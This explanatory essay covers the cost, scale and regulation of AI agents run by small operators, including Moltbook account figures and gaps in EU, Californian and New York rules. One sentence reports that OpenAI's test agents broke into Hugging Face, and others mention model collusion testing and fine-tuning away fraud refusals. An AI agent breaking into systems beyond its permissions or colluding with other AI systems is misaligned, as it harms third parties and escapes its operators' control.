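# Many small AI agents and the gap in their regulation

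## What an AI agent is and what it costs to run many

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human supervision. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent told to find a cheaper supplier of headphones and order twenty pairs can open a browser, compare offers, fill in the order form and pay. Anyone with a payment card can use the underlying models and pay roughly by the word, so one person can run dozens of agents at once and a small firm can run hundreds.

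Most AI-specific law places its heaviest duties on the companies that develop the largest models, or on uses that a statute lists as high-risk. A reseller's purchasing agent will often fall into neither category. How much that matters depends on how agents work, who can stop them and what it costs to run forty of them.

### The working loop

An agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The program first sends the model a text containing the goal, standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a place to run code and a payment service. The model replies with text that includes a request, for example to open a page, run a search or pay an invoice. The model cannot do these things itself, so the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back. The model then uses the result to produce its next request.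 This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the program reaches a limit that a person set.

The sending back of the whole lot is what makes agents expensive. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded eight models working through 500 programming problems, four times each. In every round the program carried the full history forward unchanged, so on round thirty the model processed everything from the first twenty-nine again. These tasks used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. (A token is the unit in which providers bill text. Kimi's *Model Pricing* puts it at roughly three to four characters of ordinary English.)

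An agent can start the loop without a person at the keyboard. OpenClaw, a free agent program by the developer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's own computer and can wake on a timer. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes this "heartbeat" for agents on an online forum. Every four hours or more, the agent wakes, browses the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant until the next cycle.

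A scripted bot also works unattended, but a programmer has fixed its steps in advance. A price script might read the number at a set spot on a rival's page every hour and set the seller's own price one percent lower. If the rival redesigns the page, the script stops or picks up the wrong number. An agent with the same job can look for the price elsewhere on the page, may notice that the offer is for a refurbished model, and may write to the rival to ask. People use agents for this flexibility, but it also means an operator cannot list in advance everything an agent may do. The distinction is not always sharp in practice, since a script can do the routine checks and call an agent for unusual cases.

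An agent in the sense above does not need a will of its own. A person supplies the goal, and the model picks the steps. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026) repeats a remark by Petar Radanliev of the University of Oxford that the agents on one much-discussed website showed "automated coordination, not self-directed decision-making". Software that fits this description can still be an agent in that sense.

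### Who stands behind an agent

For example, a sole trader who resells consumer electronics online might use 40 agents: 16 to compare prices, 4 to buy stock, 10 to write and update listings, and 10 to answer customers.

The trader is the agents' *operator*, the person or firm that sets an agent running and can stop it. She is also their *user*, the person whose instructions an agent acts on. In a business this small, the same person usually has both roles. But if she pays a freelance technician to run the agents from his own account, he is the operator and she remains the user.

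She may rely on two kinds of company. A *model provider* develops or serves the AI model inside the agent. An *agent provider* offers ready-made agents. If she subscribes to a ready-made customer-service agent instead of assembling her own, the seller is her agent provider, and it may itself rent the model from another company.

Anyone can download the files of an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's involvement, but some of these models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is in what Kimi calls the "3T class", meaning it has about three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte per parameter, the files would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The trader would have to rent such a model from Moonshot or a hosting company, although smaller open-weight models fit on a single machine.

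An agent can also start other agents, called *sub-agents*, to do parts of its task. In testing, Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, and sometimes more than a thousand, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its leading model. The trader's 40 agents could therefore be one lead agent and 39 sub-agents, and a law that required her to register "each agent" would have to specify whether she has one agent or 40.

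Agents that share work or influence one another form a *swarm*, whether or not one operator runs them all. The trader's forty agents are a swarm with a single operator. The price agents pass their findings to the buying agents, which tell the listing agents what has arrived, and the trader can switch them all off. Forty agents running unrelated errands for forty strangers are not a swarm. They would become one if the strangers were rival resellers and each agent kept adjusting its prices to the others', but no single person could stop that swarm. Having one operator does not guarantee control either, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

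The trader is invented, but people have already tried most of what she does. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in commercial settings, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business. In the current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages inventory, orders, pricing and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial, over a simulated year. Anthropic presented a real shop in its own office as the logical next step after the simulation. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. These trials make the trader plausible, but they were run by specialists and closely watched, so they don't show that she would make a profit.

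### The daily bill for 40 agents

Model providers charge separately for input (text the model reads) and output (text it writes). They charge much less for rereading text the model has recently processed, which they store in a cache.

Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model that Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. The input and output prices are 20% lower than the previous version's (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, in October 2026 and promised to release the full files by November 4. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, lists a 90% discount for cached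 input (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which brings the price to $0.20 per million tokens, the same as Anthropic's.

The remaining figures are assumptions. Suppose each agent completes ten small tasks a day, such as checking one product across several shops or dealing with one customer's complaint, so the 40 agents complete 400. Suppose each task starts with 8,000 tokens of instructions and takes ten rounds. The model writes 500 tokens in each round, and a tool returns 1,500 more after each of the first nine, so the text grows by 2,000 tokens from one round to the next.

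New input then totals 8,000 + (9 × 2,000) = 26,000 tokens. From round two on, the model also rereads the earlier text from the cache, which adds 8,000 tokens in round two, 10,000 in round three and so on up to 24,000 in round ten, for a total of 144,000. Output is 10 × 500 = 5,000 tokens.

| | Tokens per task | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 26,000 | $0.208 | $0.052 |
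| Input reread from the cache | 144,000 | $0.029 | $0.029 |
| Output | 5,000 | $0.200 | $0.050 |
| Cost of one task | | $0.437 | $0.131 |
| Cost of 400 tasks (one day) | | $174.72 | $52.32 |

That is about $4.37 per agent per day with the leading model, Fable 5.2, and $1.31 with the open-weight one, Kimi. For all 40 agents, a 30-day month would cost roughly $5,240 or $1,570. If she used Fable 5.2 for the four agents that spend money on stock and Kimi for the other 36, a day would cost about $65. These figures leave out taxes, any extra charge for putting text into the cache, the computer that runs the surrounding program, and the fees of the marketplaces and payment services she uses.

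The result is sensitive to the assumptions, and changing them would mostly raise the cost. Kimi's cache lasts five minutes by default. A customer-service agent that waits an hour for each reply will miss the cache every time and be charged the full input price for all 170,000 tokens. If this happened on every task, the daily bill would rise to $624 with Fable 5.2 and $156 with Kimi.

Cost grows faster than the number of rounds because each round adds to what the agent must reread. A fifty-round task costs $2.40 with Fable 5.2, 5.5 times as much as a ten-round task, and $1.01 with Kimi, 7.7 times as much. With Kimi, rereading becomes the largest cost. Bai and colleagues examined one of their eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in detail and also found that reading from the cache was the largest cost in every phase of the work, despite its low price per token.

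The trader could not forecast her bill precisely either. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The models' predictions of their own token use were inaccurate and consistently too low. The study covers only programming. Answering a complaint about a late parcel is presumably more uniform work, but she would still be wise to set a spending cap.

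As a rough check on the estimate in the table, Artificial Analysis ran Kimi K3.1 Pro through its set of benchmarks at an average cost of $2.11 per task. At that rate, 400 tasks would cost $844 a day, about sixteen times the estimate. The benchmarks include difficult science and programming problems, so the figure better reflects the cost of hard tasks than of simple ones like relisting headphones. Running the agents on the open-weight model could therefore cost from about $50 to more than $800 a day, depending on what they do. A one-person business could afford the low end of that range, but at the high end the agents would have to earn a good deal to cover their cost.

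### What Moltbook's account numbers show

The best-known figures on how many agents one person may control come from Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents were supposed to post, within days of its opening on January 28, 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, built it by instructing an AI and said that he had not written any of the code. The security company Wiz found that he had left the database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported 1.5 million registered agents and only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the site was showing more than 1.6 million agents by February 5. With the same 17,000 owners, that would be about 94 agents each.

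Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, accounted for a good part of the total. On February 2, eWeek reported that he had posted about registering 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Four days later, Huamani wrote that he had directed his agent to register one million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports only that he *could* register a million in minutes. Because these reports differ, it is worth subtracting each figure separately from the total.

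| Accounts counted | Number | Per owner (17,000 owners) |
|---|---|---|
| All registered agents, February 5 | 1,600,000 | 94 |
| Without 500,000 from Nagli | 1,100,000 | 65 |
| Without 1,000,000 from Nagli | 600,000 | 35 |
| Agents that posted or commented in Li's data | 22,020 | 1.3 |

Even the corrected ratios are unreliable, partly because Wiz counted the owners several days before the site showed 1.6 million agents. Registration was also free and had no rate limit, so if one researcher could add half a million accounts, others may have added thousands without announcing it. Each agent's record held a token that a person could use to claim it, which suggests that an account could exist before anybody claimed it. If so, dividing all accounts by all owners would count unclaimed agents as owned. Several owners may also be the same person. Li found that between 18% and 29% of agents, depending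 on how regularly they posted, belonged to Twitter accounts with no followers, which suggests that people were using throwaway identities.

The counts show that one person could create an enormous number of accounts, at almost no cost, on a site that had no way to check them. The number of agents running can't be inferred from these counts. Wiz noted that Moltbook had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a human with a script, so some of the "agents" may not have contained a model.

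Activity is a better guide than registration to how many agents are in use. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* put the total at just over 124,000 posts when the site was claiming 1.5 million agents, or about one post for every twelve accounts. Li's dataset holds 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments, written by 22,020 agents. Of these figures, 22,020 is the best estimate of how many agents people actually used on Moltbook, and it is about 1.5% of the number registered. It covers only one website in its first days, perhaps incompletely, so it cannot be used as a count of agents in the wider economy.

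Li also tried to estimate how many of these agents were acting without a person prompting them. An agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person posts at irregular times. For each author, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. A result below 0.5 means regular posting and suggests a timer, while a result above 1.0 suggests human prompting. Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5% scored below 0.5, 36.8% scored above 1.0, and the rest fell in between.

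An outage made it possible to test the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% belonged to the irregular group, as one would expect if their owners were paying close attention to them. However, the method cannot distinguish an agent from a simple script on a timer, since both post at regular intervals. Regular gaps are therefore evidence that no human was prompting, but they do not show that a model was choosing.

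The same data contain a swarm of four accounts that could pass for unrelated users. They wrote around 130,000 comments, 32% of the total, and were active about 12 seconds apart. Li calls this industrial-scale bot farming. The timing suggests that a single operator ran all four accounts, but it doesn't show who that was.

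## Which agents today's AI laws cover

None of the main AI-specific laws bases duties on the number of agents a person runs, so someone who runs forty has much the same duties as someone who runs one. Under the European Union's AI Act, the heaviest duties depend on a system's intended use and the amount of computation used to train a model. Under laws in California and New York, they depend on training computation and the size of the company that developed the model.

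For example, suppose the trader sells from Dublin to customers across the EU and has assembled her 40 agents herself from a rented model and a free agent program.

### Agents in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as decisions or content, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A purchasing agent meets every part of that definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* concludes that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".

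Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself, because most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs a third-party safety assessment. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count. Comparing headphone prices, buying stock and answering complaints about late parcels are not listed.

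The Act classifies a system by its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents, which is harder to determine for an agent that can do almost anything. Under the Commission's draft, a system counts as high-risk if those materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote such uses. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules and warns that they could cover both providers and deployers of agentic systems.

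That warning is fair, but a company that sells general-purpose agents can avoid the result by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials, and most presumably will. The trader's agents should also stay outside the class, because she has given them only narrow commercial purposes. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

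### Who has which duties, and from when

The Act divides duties between a *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, who uses the system under its own authority. An agent provider will usually count as a provider under the Act, and an operator as a deployer. For high-risk systems, most of the duties fall on the provider, who must manage risks, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, check that it complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and suspend it if it becomes dangerous.

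A trader who builds and uses her own agents is probably both their provider and their deployer, because under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no deployer duties, so a hobbyist who runs dozens of forum accounts for fun could have fewer duties than a shopkeeper with one customer-service agent.

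The trader already has some duties. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to businesses of any size. Since August 2, 2026, the provider of a system that deals directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text or images must mark the output in a machine-readable way. The Commission adopted guidelines on these transparency duties on July 20, 2026, and its press release lists AI agents among the systems they concern (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

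The trader's ten customer-service agents must therefore identify themselves as AI, as must a buying agent that writes to a salesperson at a supplier. Her listing agents' output must be marked as AI-generated, although she may be able to rely on marks that the model provider adds. The 16 price agents read web pages and don't communicate with anyone, so the transparency rules hardly affect them. Fines for breaking these rules can be up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover. For a small business, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so with a turnover of €400,000 she would risk at most €12,000.

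She must also support AI literacy, a duty that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened in July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them, but need not guarantee any particular level. If she has no employees, this duty might cover only the freelance technician who runs her agents.

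The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. Until December 2, 2027, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply even to agents that make decisions about people's jobs or loans.

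### The computation used to train a model

The AI Act regulates an agent separately from the model inside it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that different companies may be responsible for the two. When the trader rents a model from Anthropic, Anthropic has the legal duties for the model, and she has the ones for the agent.

The Act's most demanding duties for models apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens is almost exactly at the threshold (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵). The Commission can also designate a model on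 other grounds, and according to its answers on agents, autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, 24 providers had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta had refused. The code requires signatories to test a model with tools attached, as an agent would use it, and to consider whether it might collude with other AI systems. So some testing that benefits the trader's customers happens before she rents anything. But a model provider cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions its customers will choose, and it will not have tested the model with her supplier accounts and payment card.

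In November 2026, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### California, New York and Singapore

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of *frontier models*, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they applied it to each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, including reporting critical safety incidents.

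New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and applies from January 2027. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

A small business could not afford to reach 10²⁶ operations, by a rough calculation. Suppose one rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. At the same rates, reaching the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, still far more than the trader could afford. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a trigger based on the developer avoids the difficulty of classifying an agent by its purpose, but that limiting the law to large developers may miss the risks of highly capable agents that smaller organisations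 develop or deploy.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework instead addresses the organisations that deploy agents, whatever their size and whoever trained the model. It recommends limiting in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, making named people accountable for it, testing and monitoring it, and telling its users what it can do and what remains their responsibility. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. For the trader, this could mean a spending limit on each buying agent and a rule that she confirms any unusually large order.

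Of the texts compared here, Singapore's fits her business best because it deals with what she controls, permissions and approvals, rather than with training computation. But it is voluntary, and the operators most likely to cause trouble are probably the least likely to read it.

| Law or framework | What brings the heaviest duties | Threshold | What it means for the trader's 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
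| EU AI Act, AI systems | Intended use | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Disclosure, marking and AI literacy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training computation | 10²⁵ operations | No duties |
| California | Training computation and developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | No duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | Training computation and developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | No duties |
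| Singapore | None, because it is voluntary | None | Recommendations |

### When the agents screen job applicants

Suppose the trader is hiring two people to pack parcels and has ten of her agents read applications, rank candidates and draft rejections. The software hasn't changed, but recruitment is an Annex III use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk system. From December 2, 2027, her agents would count as a high-risk system.

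She could not avoid this by dividing the work among several agents. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if some of them would be exempt alone. Making the final choice herself would not help either, because a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and ranking candidates on their personal data almost certainly counts as profiling.

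Her duties depend heavily on whether she is a deployer or a provider. If she buys a product sold for recruitment, she is its deployer and the seller has most of the duties. If she turns a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk into a recruitment tool, she becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the company that sold her the agent must then give her documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. The draft guidelines already give agent providers a strong reason to write such an exclusion, so a small business that ignores one could have all of a provider's duties and no right to the company's help.

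The Omnibus lets small firms use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size. This reduces the paperwork, but the technical requirements may be harder to meet. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. An agent that relies on a rented model may change whenever the provider updates the model, and the trader has little means of tracing the effect.

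She might avoid the rules for a while by starting before they apply, because high-risk systems already in use by then are covered only after a significant change in their design. It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying model counts as such a change. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission still plans to issue guidelines on "substantial modification", a related concept.

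If she used the agents for hiring in the United States, California's frontier law and New York State's RAISE Act still would not cover her, because she would not have developed a frontier model. New York City, however, has required employers since 2023 to obtain a bias audit before they use automated tools that substantially assist hiring decisions. Because the city's law depends on how the employer uses the tool, it can cover a small operator that the RAISE Act does not.

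### When the trader modifies a model or uses an open-weight one

Now suppose the agents sell only headphones again, but she fine-tunes the model by training it further on her past conversations with customers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

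Even in an extreme case, her project would fall far below the Commission's figures and the thresholds in California and New York. If she trained all three trillion parameters of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro on ten million tokens, then by the six-times rule, she would use 6 × 3 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. The lowest of the Commission's figures, about 3.3 × 10²², is some 180 times higher.

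The computation threshold makes sense as protection for small firms, which could not document a model that someone else built, but it is a weaker measure of danger. A short round of training that teaches the model to answer customers more politely could use as much computation as one that removes its refusal to help with fraud, and both would stay under the threshold.

Running an open-weight model changes her duties even less. The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from the transparency duties or the high-risk rules, so her customer-service agents must still disclose that they are AI. The model's developer may gain more, because it can skip some documentation if the licence is free and open-source, unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that rents her a model can see unusual use and close her account, but the model's developer can do neither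 if she runs the model on her own computer, and the Act adds no duty for her to make up for this.

### The case that these laws regulate the wrong thing

Gardhouse and colleagues trace such gaps to the AI Act's design. In their view, the Act regulates discrete products and assumes that a provider can describe a product's risks when it enters the market. But an agent's risks depend on what people connect it to afterwards. If the trader gives a buying agent access to her business bank account, it can do far more damage than before, but the legal duties stay the same because the agent's intended purpose, training computation and developer have not changed.

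Gardhouse and colleagues support this with the office vending machine described earlier. When Anthropic's improved system ran a similar shop at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A retail agent can fail this badly without being classed as high-risk, and the Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a study in which experts reviewed 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. That study is from March 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the final text, so the share may be lower today.

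The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this criticism. Under them, the uses that a provider's materials promote count as well as those its terms exclude, and linked agents are assessed together. The assessment still starts from the provider's description, so the guidelines do not help when an operator gives an agent a new tool for the same purpose.

Another objection is the *many-hands problem*. When many people shape what an agent does, responsibility, control and knowledge are divided, and nobody sees the whole risk. Suppose a buying agent orders 2,000 pairs of headphones instead of 20. The cause might be the model, the free agent program, a browser tool that misread the page, the technician's settings or the trader's instruction. Each person holds part of the evidence. The Act gives different roles different duties, but it relies on those further down the chain getting enough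 information from those above them. Gardhouse and colleagues find that even the high-risk rules, which require a provider to design measures for human oversight, do not clearly require the deployer to carry them out.

Tool makers are the clearest omission. A company that supplies the browser tool or the payment connection provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so it falls outside the Act's main categories, although its product determines what the agent can do. The Omnibus requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but exempts suppliers that publish free and open-source tools. The trader's agents are not high-risk, so the Act requires no agreement with the makers of their tools.

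Much of this analysis concerns agents that are high-risk and use a model with systemic risk. The Act applies most fully to these agents. The trader's agents are not high-risk, and they may not use a model with systemic risk either. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right about the gaps in how the Act covers high-risk agents that use such models, the problem is worse for small operators than they describe.

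### The laws that already bind small operators

The trader must still obey many laws that have nothing to do with AI and apply whether or not she has trained a large model. EU data protection law applies when her agents read customers' names, addresses and order histories. Consumer law forbids misleading listings, whether she or an agent wrote them, and fraud is a crime whatever tool a person uses. Since 2019, California has also prohibited deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something.

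Nannini and colleagues develop this view, arguing that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside its own software and the people whose rights it affects. They advise agent providers to begin with an inventory of actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They list data protection law and the AI Act's transparency rules for a customer-service agent, and add the Digital Services Act for one that publishes on online platforms. Data protection law already restricts solely automated decisions about the job applicants, a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. Gardhouse and colleagues do not reject this approach either, and recommend that governments make more use of contract, tort and financial law.

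The reply shows that small operators do not work in a legal vacuum, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave AI law as it is. Data protection law requires safeguards in advance, but only for personal data, which the trader's price agents may never process. Consumer and fraud law mostly apply after an agent has misled someone, and they do not require the trader to test a buying agent, cap its spending or keep a record of what it did. Enforcing them also requires an identifiable defendant. An authority can fine a shop in Dublin with a registered address, but not the unknown operator of four forum accounts.

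## Why many small operators are harder to oversee than a few large providers

The AI Office is the European Commission department that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, it sent those providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It could do this because it knew which companies to write to, whereas no authority has a list of people who run forty agents from home.

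The argument that small operators are harder to oversee has four premises:

1. Supervision takes time for every operator and every action.
2. Cheap agents multiply operators and actions faster than anyone can add supervisors.
3. Small operators keep fewer records than large providers, and have less expertise and less reputation at stake.
4. Outsiders see less of what small operators' agents do.

If all four are true, people will check a smaller share of agents' actions as agents spread, and small operators will account for most of the unchecked actions.

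### The hours that checking takes

Suppose each of the trader's 40 agents takes 200 consequential actions a day, such as paying an invoice, changing a price or promising a refund, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. That comes to 40 × 200 × 30 = 240,000 seconds, or about 67 hours of checking a day. She would need eight or nine full-time employees just to review the agents' actions, in a business she otherwise runs alone.

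Two hundred is high for a business like hers. The earlier cost estimate was based on ten small tasks per agent per day, and many steps in those tasks only involve reading web pages. If each task ends in one consequential action, she has 400 actions a day to review, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. At $20 an hour, each review costs about 17 cents, while Kimi does the whole task for 13 cents. She could still check everything, though it would more than double her costs.

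Thirty seconds, however, is probably too short for anything complicated. She could notice that an agent had ordered 2,000 pairs of headphones instead of 20, but to find out why, she would have to read the record of the task. Under the earlier assumptions, the record of a ten-round task contains about 18,000 tokens of requests and web pages, or roughly 10,000 words.

People who monitor AI systems for a living describe the same difficulty. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops held in spring 2025 and a review of 87 papers. (The report gives total attendance as "over 250", but its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216.) Complaints about the cost of human review, and the difficulty of keeping it up as a system gains users, came up in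 both the workshops and the papers. Participants also said that long agent tasks strain their resources. These opinions support the premise, but the report doesn't measure how long a review takes.

A regulator would inspect operators rather than individual actions. Suppose it has 100 inspectors who each work 220 days a year, and each inspection takes one inspector five days. Together they can complete 4,400 inspections a year. If there are 17,000 operators, the number of owners that Wiz counted on Moltbook, each would be inspected about once every four years. A country could easily have more operators than that one website did.

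An inspection of this kind would look mainly at permissions, settings and records. If the trader's 16 price agents all have the same set-up, inspecting them should take little longer than inspecting one. The inspector would still need to read some logs, because an agent can handle the same task differently each time. Even so, the regulator's workload depends more on the number of operators than on the number of actions, which is mostly the operator's problem.

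### How many supervisors there are

In the EU, large providers and small operators mostly have different supervisors. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* explains that the AI Office oversees general-purpose models, AI systems made by the same company as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most of the rest. The AI Office therefore oversees an agent that OpenAI sells with its own model, while an Irish authority oversees the trader's agents, which she built around a rented model.

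The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its full powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission answer reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis counted 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit.

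More staff are due to arrive. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported an expansion by 38 people. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 contract jobs over 2027, initially for one year each, but the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment depending on the budget.

Many observers think 71 people is too few. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found staffing and budget constraints had hampered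 enforcement. Still, 71 people is about three for each of the 24 companies that had signed the code of practice for general-purpose models.

National authorities have far more operators to deal with. They check systems once they are on the market, and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On July 29, 2026, Germany gave most of this work to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that also regulates telecommunications. A draft of the German law published by the Bundestag estimated that the agency would need 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. In January 2026, the agency had the equivalent of 34.18 full-time staff supervising compliance with both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, out of about 1,283 in its telecommunications branch, according to a government answer to the Bundestag.

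If the 33.2 specialists did nothing but inspections, at the same 44 a year each, they would need more than eleven years to reach 17,000 operators. Their other duties, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), include handling complaints, coordinating with other authorities, and running an advice service for small firms and a test environment where companies can try out new systems. Financial and media regulators cover their own sectors, which reduces the workload somewhat. But the illustration with 100 inspectors was generous, since it assumed about three times the specialist staff that the German government planned.

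### Whether agents are multiplying faster

The number of agents can grow faster than the number of officials. At the prices worked out earlier, the trader could go from 40 agents to 80 for as little as $52 a day and have the new ones running the same afternoon. The Commission, by contrast, set a September 2026 deadline for people to express interest in jobs that may open during 2027.

Inspections become less frequent only if the number of operators grows faster than the number of inspectors, and nobody seems to have measured how fast the number of operators is growing. Adding 40 people to the AI Office's two units would increase their staff by 56%. If the imagined inspectorate grew at that rate, from 100 people to 156, while the number of operators doubled from 17,000 to 34,000, the interval between inspections would lengthen from about four years to five. If the number of operators grew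 by only 20%, the interval would shorten to three years.

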